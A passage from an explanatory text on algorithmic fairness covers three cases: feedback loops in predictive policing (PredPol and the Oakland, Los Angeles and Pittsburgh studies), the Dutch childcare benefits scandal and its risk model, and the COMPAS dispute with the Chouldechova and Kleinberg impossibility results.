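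Real systems also drop old records, which can send every patrol to one district even when both have equal crime. If the files hold only three records and each new one replaces an old one at random, all three will eventually come from the same district, and the officer will never visit the other again. If district A starts with two records and district B with one, A has a two-in-three chance of ending up with every patrol, and B has a one-in-three chance.

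When crime rates differ, patrols eventually concentrate in one district even if the system keeps every record. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second will eventually receive all the patrols. The proof concerns the very long run. If the system starts with ten records from each district and sends one patrol a day, the same equations imply that an even split would take centuries to become two to one. Patrols concentrate faster when the gap in crime rates is wider. In simulations of 1,000 days, using estimated drug use in Oakland as the true crime rate, all patrols went to the busiest region when the system learned only from what patrols found.

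The table gives that region's share of patrols against each of two others. The last column uses Ensign and colleagues' formula with their Oakland figures, and gives equal weight to crimes found by patrols and crimes reported by residents.

| Busiest region compared with | Share that matches drug use | Patrol discoveries only | Discoveries and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest region | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
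| Region chosen at random | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Their correction randomly discards some of the crimes that patrols discover, keeping each with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the small example, A receives two-thirds of the visits, so the system keeps one-third of the crimes discovered there. B receives one-third, so the system keeps two-thirds. If the districts have equal crime, they then add equal numbers of records, and patrols move towards an even split. The filter does not apply to residents' reports, because these do not depend on patrols. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs in this way, its forecasts in year-long simulations fluctuated around the correct ratio.

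The filter corrects for how often officers visit a district, but not for whether they record the offences they find. If officers in A record every offence and officers in B let half go with a warning, A will end up with twice as many patrols as B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail once recorded rates stop tracking true ones. The filter also requires every district to have some chance of a visit. If a force patrols only the twenty highest-scoring squares, its officers discover no offences in the others, so the filter has no data from those squares to reweight.

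### Crimes that victims report

PredPol's main reply was that the Oakland study had used the wrong crimes. A company spokesman told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that PredPol did not predict drug offences because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Isaac points to emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist offered San Francisco's police predictions of drug crime. Still, the reply is more convincing for burglary or car theft, which victims usually report themselves. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) says that victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene about 6%. If patrol discoveries had only 6% of the weight in the urn formula, Oakland's busiest region would receive 56.9% of the patrols split between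 it and the second-busiest, almost exactly the correct 56.7%.

That result assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere, but they do not. Isaac cites British research in which unemployed, low-income and most non-white residents were less likely to report crimes. After police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, residents of the city's minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls. Missing reports make a district look safer than it is, so the likely harm is too little protection, the opposite of the harm in Oakland. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. This can identify records worth checking, but it cannot estimate how much crime goes unreported.

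The best direct test of racial effects is a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Each day officers received a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet on a side, without knowing whether PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst had drawn it. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the result.

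Total arrests in the divisions hardly changed, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Reported crime in those boxes was also two to three times as high, and arrests per crime did not rise. Across the three divisions, arrests in the boxes went from 82 to 182 for Black people, from 67 to 112 for Latinos and from 20 to 32 for white people. The increase was largest for Black people, but a test for racial differences gave a p-value of 0.40, so chance alone would often produce a gap of this size.

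Isaac recalculated the box arrests per 100,000 residents of each race and reported a significant increase for Black residents only. This is weak evidence because the test treats rates as if they were counts, so a few arrests in a small population can weigh as much as many in a large one. But Isaac is right that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, and the trial had few arrests. It also compared the software with human analysts, who may have been biased too. As The Markup (2021) observed, the founders argued that their software was no worse. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that their results do not show whether arrests are biased in general, and that forecasts of discretionary offences might turn out differently.

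Officers' conduct in a flagged square matters as much as the forecast. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, ran a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh, where police policy was for officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. Hot spots in the programme received about 13 proactive patrols a week, while comparable ones had the usual policing, which included about two. The programme's hot spots had 25.3% less serious violent crime and 39.7% fewer African-American and other non-white victims. The researchers found no sign of excess arrests of minorities. They valued the prevented crimes at $3.4 million, while the patrols cost less than $300,000, but the $3.4 million estimate was based on only 24 fewer crimes.

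Pittsburgh also had a choice between spreading patrols and preventing the most crime. Half of the hot spots had persistently high crime, and half had temporary increases and were scattered more widely across the city. Patrols cut violent crime by a larger percentage in the temporary spots, 33.3% compared with 23.8%, but prevented more crimes in total in the persistent ones. A department that cared only about the total number of crimes prevented would favour the persistent spots, and the same neighbourhoods would get most of the patrols.

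Newer simulations suggest that feedback does not always burden the same group. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on real crime data from Baltimore. Racial disparities grew over time in most scenarios. In the others, changes in recorded crime moved patrols elsewhere, and a different racial group received the most attention at the end than at the start.

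### Current use and the European ban

These methods remain common in Britain. Amnesty International found that 32 of 45 local forces had used area-based tools and 11 had used tools to profile or make predictions about individuals, according to a news report that Glasswings reposted as *UK use of predictive policing is racist and should be banned* (2025). The count doesn't measure the tools' effect on arrests. Amnesty calls the systems a modern form of racial profiling, while police say they put officers where they are most needed. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the campaign group Liberty calls for binding rules on what data police may feed into such systems and independent tests before any force uses them.

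The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, but predictive policing has continued. In July 2026 the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, covered it in *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, part of a series on the strategies that shape public safety in the United States, and called it one of the most debated of them.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. A police force may not, for instance, score residents as likely thieves from their age, nationality and address alone. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Systems that predict individual offending partly from other evidence generally count as high-risk, so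 they are subject to legal duties but not banned. The ban generally does not cover forecasts for places, including the kind that Lum and Isaac simulated in Oakland, because it concerns predictions about people.

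## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the state's childcare benefit scheme. The affair became public in 2018 and brought down the government in 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concentrates on a risk model that used nationality, and the country's data protection authority found that use discriminatory. But the model only selected applications for officials to check. The parents' debts came from how officials applied the law after a check, and accounts of the scandal often don't separate the model's role from the officials' role.

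About 583,000 households received the benefit in 2020. The state pays it as an advance, before checking the details, and claims back any excess later. That leaves the scheme open to abuse, and from 2011 politicians pressed for a tougher approach. The pressure then grew after a fraud case in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

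### How the model selected applications

The tax authority introduced its "risk classification model" in 2013. The most detailed public account of it is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The data protection authority's investigators questioned staff and obtained eight of the model's scorecards.

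The tax authority trained the model to predict whether an application was incorrect, not whether it was fraudulent. It used examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. If officials drew those examples from earlier checks, the model also learned from their choices about whom to check. The model used a few dozen indicators, including the number of children and the distance between home and nursery. It assigned points to each indicator on a scorecard and combined them into a risk score between 0 and 1.

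Every month the model scored all new applications and changes, and staff checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. In another account, the tax authority said that staff in principle checked every case scoring above 0.8, then the highest-scoring cases below that. The official who received a case could not see which indicators had raised its score.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, with a nine-point difference between the two categories on the May 2018 scorecard. The model counted someone with a Dutch and a Turkish passport as Dutch, and it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The scorecards contradict a press report in the AI Incident Database that says dual nationality was a big risk indicator.

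The indicator therefore cannot explain why the model would select parents of foreign descent who held Dutch passports. The number of checks also limits how many of the accusations the model can explain. At 100 a month, it would have sent officials about 7,000 applications in six years, far fewer than the number of parents accused, though the 0.8 rule may have added to the 7,000.

### Searches by hand

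Officials themselves also searched the records by nationality. In July 2013 the tax authority ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality to spot sudden increases. In one email, an employee proposed listing the 2014 applications by "ethnicity" to see whether anything looked odd. The tax authority later told the regulator that the employee had meant nationality.

Other searches began with a tip about a nursery or childminding agency. A team called CAF, set up in 2013 to find the organisers of fraud, requested data on all the parents involved, including any second nationality. Officials wanted to know how "homogeneous" the group was, because they believed organised fraud often ran through families, neighbourhoods or nationalities. Between May 2018 and February 2019 staff ran 213 queries, and every one returned nationality because the standard form included it. CAF sometimes looked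 up the model's risk scores as well, so points for being foreign could add to the suspicion against a whole nursery.

Twice in 2014, officials searched for all childcare benefit applicants of a single nationality. In January, they had a tip about 120 to 150 people whose tax returns claimed false gift deductions and came from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They suspected that someone was exploiting these people. They retrieved the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for the benefit since the start of 2013, at least 40 times as many people as the tip concerned. Their own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. In February, after two citizen numbers from an old fraud case became active again, they retrieved the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants, judged 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters.

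Suspicion of one nursery could affect many families. According to the tax information service Nextens, half of the parents at a nursery in Almere lost their benefit, and almost all of them were of foreign descent. The manual search could include Dutch citizens with a second nationality, whom the model's indicator did not affect.

### From a flag to a debt

An invented example can show how a check led to a debt. A Polish mother is registered as living in Utrecht, so she is entitled to the benefit. Her nursery costs €12,000 a year. The state advances €10,000, and she must pay the other €2,000. When she reports a change in her hours, the points for her nationality and her long journey to the nursery give her one of the 100 highest scores. An official who cannot see why she scored so high withholds her payment and asks for proof.

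Her bank statements show that she has paid €1,800 of her €2,000. Under the strict reading of the law that officials then applied, this shortfall could cost a parent the entire benefit, so she owes €10,000 rather than an amount proportional to the missing €200. If officials find the same fault in two earlier years, she owes €30,000.

Amnesty International reports that parents had to repay large sums immediately and in full over a missing signature or a late payment. When they asked what was wrong with their papers, officials often did not answer. Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. The reason for the original suspicion often remained unknown, as it did for a mother named Leysner, whose case the AI Incident Database describes.

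In the invented case, the model triggered the check but did not set the size of the bill. A Dutch mother selected at random, with the same €200 missing, would have owed the same €30,000. A model with equal error rates would have spread such bills more evenly across groups without making any of them smaller. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called the tax authority's approach disproportionately harsh, and an official advisory committee later concluded that the authority had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement.

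The way officials counted success made this worse. Amnesty International says that the tax authority had to justify its data-driven methods by seizing enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of those methods, whether or not the accusations were right. For the benefits office in the first section, an investigation was worth its cost only when the probability of an error was above 25%. If that office also counts €2,000 wrongly reclaimed from an innocent parent as a saving, the parent's loss adds to aggregate utility, every investigation brings in €1,500 after costs, and the best threshold falls to zero.

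### Why the use of nationality was discriminatory

The tax authority had a lawful reason to hold nationality data. Foreign nationals can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, and the proof they need depends on their nationality. A Dutch citizen's second nationality is irrelevant to the claim, yet in May 2018 the benefits system still held dual nationalities for 1.4 million people.

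The tax authority defended the model by saying that being foreign was never enough to produce a high score, that staff reviewed every selected case, and that the model was meant to catch mistakes before parents built up large debts. It justified the manual searches by citing its experience of organised fraud, but later conceded that it had gone too far.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied a test from human rights law. It found that Dutch and foreign applicants were in comparable positions, that the model treated them differently, and that foreigners were disadvantaged because they were more likely to be checked. The tax authority then had to show an objective justification, and it failed because a more precise indicator was available. That indicator could have been whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or a citizen of another country with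 a valid residence permit. The Polish mother in Utrecht would then have received the same score as a Dutch neighbour.

This reasoning applies whether or not foreign applicants made more mistakes. The regulator found the indicator unjustified even though it may well have improved the model's predictions for some years. For the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches, the regulator applied a stricter standard, requiring "very weighty reasons", and found none. Courts elsewhere have had to decide how far an accurate generalisation about a group can excuse unequal treatment.

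The regulator did not find race discrimination, because it had no proof that the tax authority meant to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that its use of nationality would do so. Amnesty International calls the same practice racial profiling because, in its view, the indicator rested on an assumption that people of certain origins are more likely to commit fraud. Amnesty relied largely on the regulator's report and other official documents, so the two disagree mainly about how to classify the facts. Amnesty's reading fits the searches for Ghanaians and Bulgarians better than it fits the model, which put Germans in the same group as Ghanaians and counted Turkish-Dutch citizens as Dutch. Neither report gives how often the model flagged people of each ethnic origin, which would be needed to show that it put ethnic minorities at a disadvantage.

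### Whether deleting the field would have been enough

The tax authority removed the indicator in October 2018 because nationality no longer had any "added predictive value" when it retrained the model, not because of the law. It attributed this to better public information and an improved application form, which had reduced mistakes. Another possible explanation is that the other inputs already carried the same information, in which case removing nationality would hardly have changed who was checked.

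A small invented example shows how this happens. Two districts have 1,000 applicants each. In North, 600 are foreign nationals, and in South, 100 are. Past records mark 20% of foreigners' applications as incorrect and 10% of Dutch applicants'. A model that sees only nationality gives scores of 0.20 and 0.10. A model that sees only the district gives everyone in North 0.16 (60% × 0.20 + 40% × 0.10) and everyone in South 0.11. With a threshold of 0.15, they flag:

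| Input | Foreign applicants flagged | Dutch applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 700 of 700 (100%) | 0 of 1,300 (0%) |
| District | 600 of 700 (86%) | 400 of 1,300 (31%) |

Deleting nationality narrows the gap, but a foreign applicant is still 2.8 times as likely to be checked. Dutch residents of North now come under suspicion because of their neighbours. If the recorded 20% partly reflects stricter officials, both models reproduce that bias.

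The Dutch model had dozens of indicators that could together have served as a proxy for nationality, as the district does here. Amnesty International therefore wants a ban on nationality, ethnicity "or proxies thereof" in risk scores used to look for suspects. Such a ban goes further than deleting one field, but it is hard to apply because almost any fact about a household correlates with origin. Someone would have to decide how strong a correlation is too strong, and would need data on origin to measure it.

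Privacy law makes this kind of bias harder to measure. The tax authority was right to delete its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, because it had no lawful reason to keep them. But without those records, an auditor cannot use the authority's working systems to compare how often Turkish-Dutch and other Dutch parents were flagged. When Amsterdam later tried to build a fair welfare model, it had to test for bias as well as leave out sensitive inputs.

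Deleting nationality from the model would also have left the manual searches unchanged. Officials kept requesting nationality in those searches until 2019, months after it had been removed from the model.

### Inquiries, fines and redress

The regulator's investigation took years, partly because the tax authority gave it false information. In July 2017 the tax authority wrote that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits department admitted that this was incorrect. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

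In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), from which Amnesty took much of its account of the harm to families. The government resigned the following month. A wider parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported in 2024 and blamed parliament, the government and the courts.

The regulator fined the finance minister, who is responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million for the authority's handling of nationality data, Computable reported. In a letter to parliament about the fine, the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021) recalled having endorsed the regulator's conclusions the year before. In 2022 the regulator imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

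In January 2021, the government announced the first compensation, a fixed sum of €30,000 for each recognised victim. Amnesty objected that this included nothing specifically for discrimination. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) told parliament that officials had completed the last full assessments of parents' cases by February 2026, but that many people were still waiting for payment of further damages.

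The foundation SGH, set up by Princess Laurentien, handles many of these further claims. It settles about 300 a month but needs to settle at least 675 for every eligible victim to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Those figures imply a backlog of roughly 10,000 claims, which would last until about mid-2029 at the current pace. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the MP Moinat (2026) cited a wait of 180 days before the foundation takes up a claim.

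The redress scheme has also led to the opposite mistake, compensating parents who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) says that each received €30,000 or more, a total of at least €600 million. The ministry will not reclaim the money. Wrongly refusing a victim would usually have been the worse error, so there was a case for assessing claims generously. But senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for parents whom the state had actually harmed.

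The authorities placed some affected families' children in care, and the government had promised to review the files on all of these placements. *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (EenVandaag, September 2026) reported that the review would not take place for now. The programme also described a couple whose two daughters had recently come home from a foster family.

In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support in the redress scheme (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). The state's obligations may widen further because the district court in The Hague, in a judgment published on 25 November, held it liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. On 3 December, three MPs put questions to the government about the judgment (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van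 de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

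## COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

In the Dutch case, investigators had the model's scorecards but no error rates by ethnic origin. In Florida, Northpointe, the company that made the COMPAS risk score, kept its formula secret, but the state's open-records law let journalists obtain thousands of scores, compare them with later arrests and calculate error rates by race. The journalists concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, which the company denied. Researchers then proved that the fairness measures the two sides relied on generally cannot both be satisfied.

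### What COMPAS scores and how courts use it

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In Broward County, Florida, staff fill in a questionnaire with each defendant, usually on the day of jailing or the day after. The software uses the answers and the person's criminal record, but not race, to score the risks of reoffending, violent reoffending and missing a court date, each from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

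Outsiders know only part of the COMPAS formula. The questionnaire has 137 items, but most of them record a person's needs and are not used in the risk score, according to the *Official Response to Science Advances* by equivant (formerly Northpointe). Attempts to reconstruct the score suggest that the formula is close to an ordinary linear regression. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that most risk tools in criminal justice use this older kind of statistical method. Their accuracy is moderate. Studies of six tools that American courts use before trial put the area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing.

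ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) described how American courts use such scores at every stage from setting bail onward. Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so a high score can help keep an unconvicted person in jail. Elsewhere judges see scores at sentencing, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether that was lawful. Eric Loomis, sentenced to six years in prison, argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that using his sex to calculate the score was improper.

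The court rejected both arguments and held that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate. It allowed judges to consider the score but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each score to come with written warnings, including that some studies had questioned whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. It is not obvious how a judge who has read a score can keep it from affecting the length of a sentence. Figures from Broward County support the court's view on sex. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which the county did not use.

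### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, matched their names and birth dates to court records, and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender, ignoring traffic tickets and missed court dates. In their error analysis, which covered 7,214 people, they treated a medium or high score as a flag.

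| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flag rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. Northpointe objected that medium scores should not count as flags. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

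Northpointe rejected the finding of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its main argument rests on the last row of the table, which shows that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants. The scores were also roughly calibrated. For example, according to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

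One of ProPublica's counter-arguments was wrong. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of a new arrest, and white defendants started with lower odds.

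The gap in false positive rates was real, though, and would lead to unequal average penalties if courts attached a fixed penalty to a flag. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated that among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty for a flag multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added twelve months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a mistaken flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

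### Errors in the data and in the label

Many later studies reused ProPublica's data, but it took three years for anyone to point out a mistake in how the reporters had built the two-year file. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that they had kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had a new arrest but dropped them if they did not. The file therefore contained 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the share of defendants who reoffended from 45.1% to 36.2%.

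The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. Precision falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The correction thus leaves ProPublica's main finding intact and slightly widens the gap in Northpointe's preferred measure. Northpointe had used the same file for its reply and also missed the mistake.

ProPublica had also made a claim about the formula itself. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and later arrests, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* disputes this claim. Its partial reconstruction of COMPAS suggests that the score depends non-linearly on age and, once this is accounted for, need not depend on race. Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger, and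 ProPublica's regression used only three age bands, so an effect of age could have appeared as an effect of race. The same researchers also worried that many COMPAS scores may be miscalculated.

A more basic problem is that the data use new arrests as a proxy for new offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the "false positives" in Broward County probably did reoffend without being caught. If police catch one group more often, the recorded base rates will be wrong too. Suppose 60% of each group reoffended, but police arrested 85% of the Black reoffenders and only 65% of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51% and 39%, the same as in ProPublica's file.

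Nobody knows whether anything like that happened in Broward County, and the error could run in either direction. Drug arrests can overstate minorities' offending, as in Oakland, but Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found a different pattern for violent crime in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

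Much of that difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or that communities with a history of heavy policing may cooperate less with police. Arrests for violence could therefore understate Black defendants' risk while arrests for drugs overstate it. The general COMPAS scale predicts both kinds of arrest with a single score.

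### Why the measures conflict

Even with perfect records, Northpointe and ProPublica could not both have had what they wanted. Chouldechova's proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate and N the number of people in it. The definitions of recall and the false positive rate give

TP = recall × p × N, and FP = false positive rate × (1 − p) × N.

Precision fixes the ratio of mistaken flags to correct ones:

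FP / TP = (1 − precision) / precision.

Substituting the first line into the second and rearranging gives

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

In the benefits office from the first section, precision and recall were both 60% in each group, while the base rates were 20% and 40%. The false positive rates then have to be

group A: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10%

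group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 26.7%.

These are the rates in the original table. The office could instead equalise a different pair of measures while leaving group A as it is, and use the formula to calculate the resulting trade-off in group B.

| What the office makes equal across the groups | Recall in B | Precision in B | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision (the present model) | 60% | 60% | 26.7% |
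| Precision and false positive rate | 22.5% | 60% | 10% |
| Recall and false positive rate | 60% | 80% | 10% |

The second row would protect careful applicants in group B, but the office would miss 310 of the group's 400 wrong applications, up from 160. Chouldechova estimates that the same approach would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants in Broward County from 28% to around 70%. The third row needs a model that is better at separating group B's wrong applications from its correct ones. Without one, the office could still equalise recall and false positive rates by flagging another 133 careful applicants in group A, but this would help nobody. Chouldechova thinks that, in at least some cases, it is best to let precision differ between the groups, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each.

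Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, and its value is the actual probability that the label is true.
- People whose label is true have the same average score in both groups.
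- People whose label is false have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated score, the group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people whose label is true and y the average score of everyone else. Then

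px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x).

If wrong applications average a score of 0.6 in both groups at the benefits office, correct applications must average 0.10 in group A and 0.27 in group B. The two values of y can match only if p is the same in both groups, or if x is 1, which makes y zero and the predictions perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

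Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score always meets them in that case, but such a score is useless for choosing whom to investigate. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* adds that two groups with the same average risk can still have different false positive rates under a single threshold, if one group has more people at very high risk.

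The size of the gap depends on how accurate the score is. If wrong applications had an average score of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the averages for correct applications would be 0.03 and 0.07, a difference few people would object to. The theorem therefore does not show that fairness is impossible or that every large gap is excusable, though people often read it that way. The proof also takes the labels as given, so it cannot show whether base rates differ because of what people did or because of where police looked. The theorem applies to judges' own estimates of risk as much as to a computer's, so replacing software with human judgement does not avoid the conflict.

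The theorem also does not identify which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation. The choice tends to depend on the interests of whoever is choosing. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* observes that governments often prefer measures of how reliable their flags are, while civil rights groups often prefer measures of who gets investigated.

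### What fairness constraints cost in Broward County

To say what equal treatment costs, one needs an objective as well as a fairness measure. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* uses violent crime prevented, minus the cost of detention. Let c be the cost of detaining one person, expressed as a fraction of a violent crime, and r(x) the probability that a defendant with record x would commit a violent crime if released. Let d(x) be 1 if the court detains that defendant and 0 if it does not. The expected utility of a rule is then

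u = E[d(x) × (r(x) − c)].

As with the benefits office's investigations, detaining someone adds to the total only if their risk is above the break-even point, which here is c. The best rule is therefore to detain everyone whose risk is above c and nobody whose risk is below it, whatever their race.

The same reasoning holds if the number of jail places is fixed. Suppose a court tries to equalise detention rates by jailing a white defendant with a 15% risk of committing a violent crime and releasing a Black defendant with a 25% risk. Jailing the second defendant instead of the first would prevent an expected 0.1 violent crimes without increasing the number of people detained. Such improvements are always possible unless the court applies a single risk threshold to all defendants.

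The researchers then estimated how much less violent crime a court would prevent if it departed from that rule. They took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data, trained a new model of violent reoffending that did not use race, and imagined a court that detained 30% of them. They looked for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime under each constraint.

| Constraint | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
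|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative, so 9% means 109 violent crimes where there would otherwise have been 100. But the single threshold would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

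The theorem is sound, but the percentages depend on several assumptions. The objective assigns the same harm to every violent crime and the same harm to every detention, although jailing the only carer of young children does more damage than jailing someone who lives alone. It also leaves out long-term effects. The researchers acknowledge these simplifications, and say that harms which vary from person to person would not change the mathematics much but would be hard to estimate.

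The study counted violent arrests over two years, but pretrial detention prevents crime only until the case ends. The number of crimes at stake is therefore probably smaller than the study's count, even if its percentages are right. The study also selected defendants by the rule that Barenstein later criticised, which kept recent reoffenders but dropped recent non-reoffenders. This inflates the amount of violent crime in the sample, though it probably affects a relative increase less.

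The formula also assumes that detaining a would-be offender prevents the crime. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a risk score predicts only what happens without intervention. Some defendants would stay out of trouble whether or not a court demanded cash bail, and others would reoffend either way. Bail would stop some from offending, but it might lead others to offend, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. Two people with a 25% risk can respond to bail in different ways, and a court that wants to prevent crime should then treat them differently, which a threshold on risk alone would not do.

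The 9% estimate is for one county, one model and one detention rate, and in some other public programmes the trade-off from narrowing such gaps has been negligible. A court can also make the conflict less severe without using separate thresholds. It could raise the threshold for everyone, so that it wrongly detains fewer people of any race, or supervise risky defendants in the community, so that each mistake does less harm.

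Separate thresholds would also face a legal obstacle. A court that released a Black defendant and detained an equally risky white one would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. *Reprogramming Fairness* nevertheless proposes equal error rates for sentencing algorithms, modeled on affirmative action in university admissions. The Supreme Court largely ended that practice in 2023, which makes the analogy harder to defend.

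### What judges do with the scores

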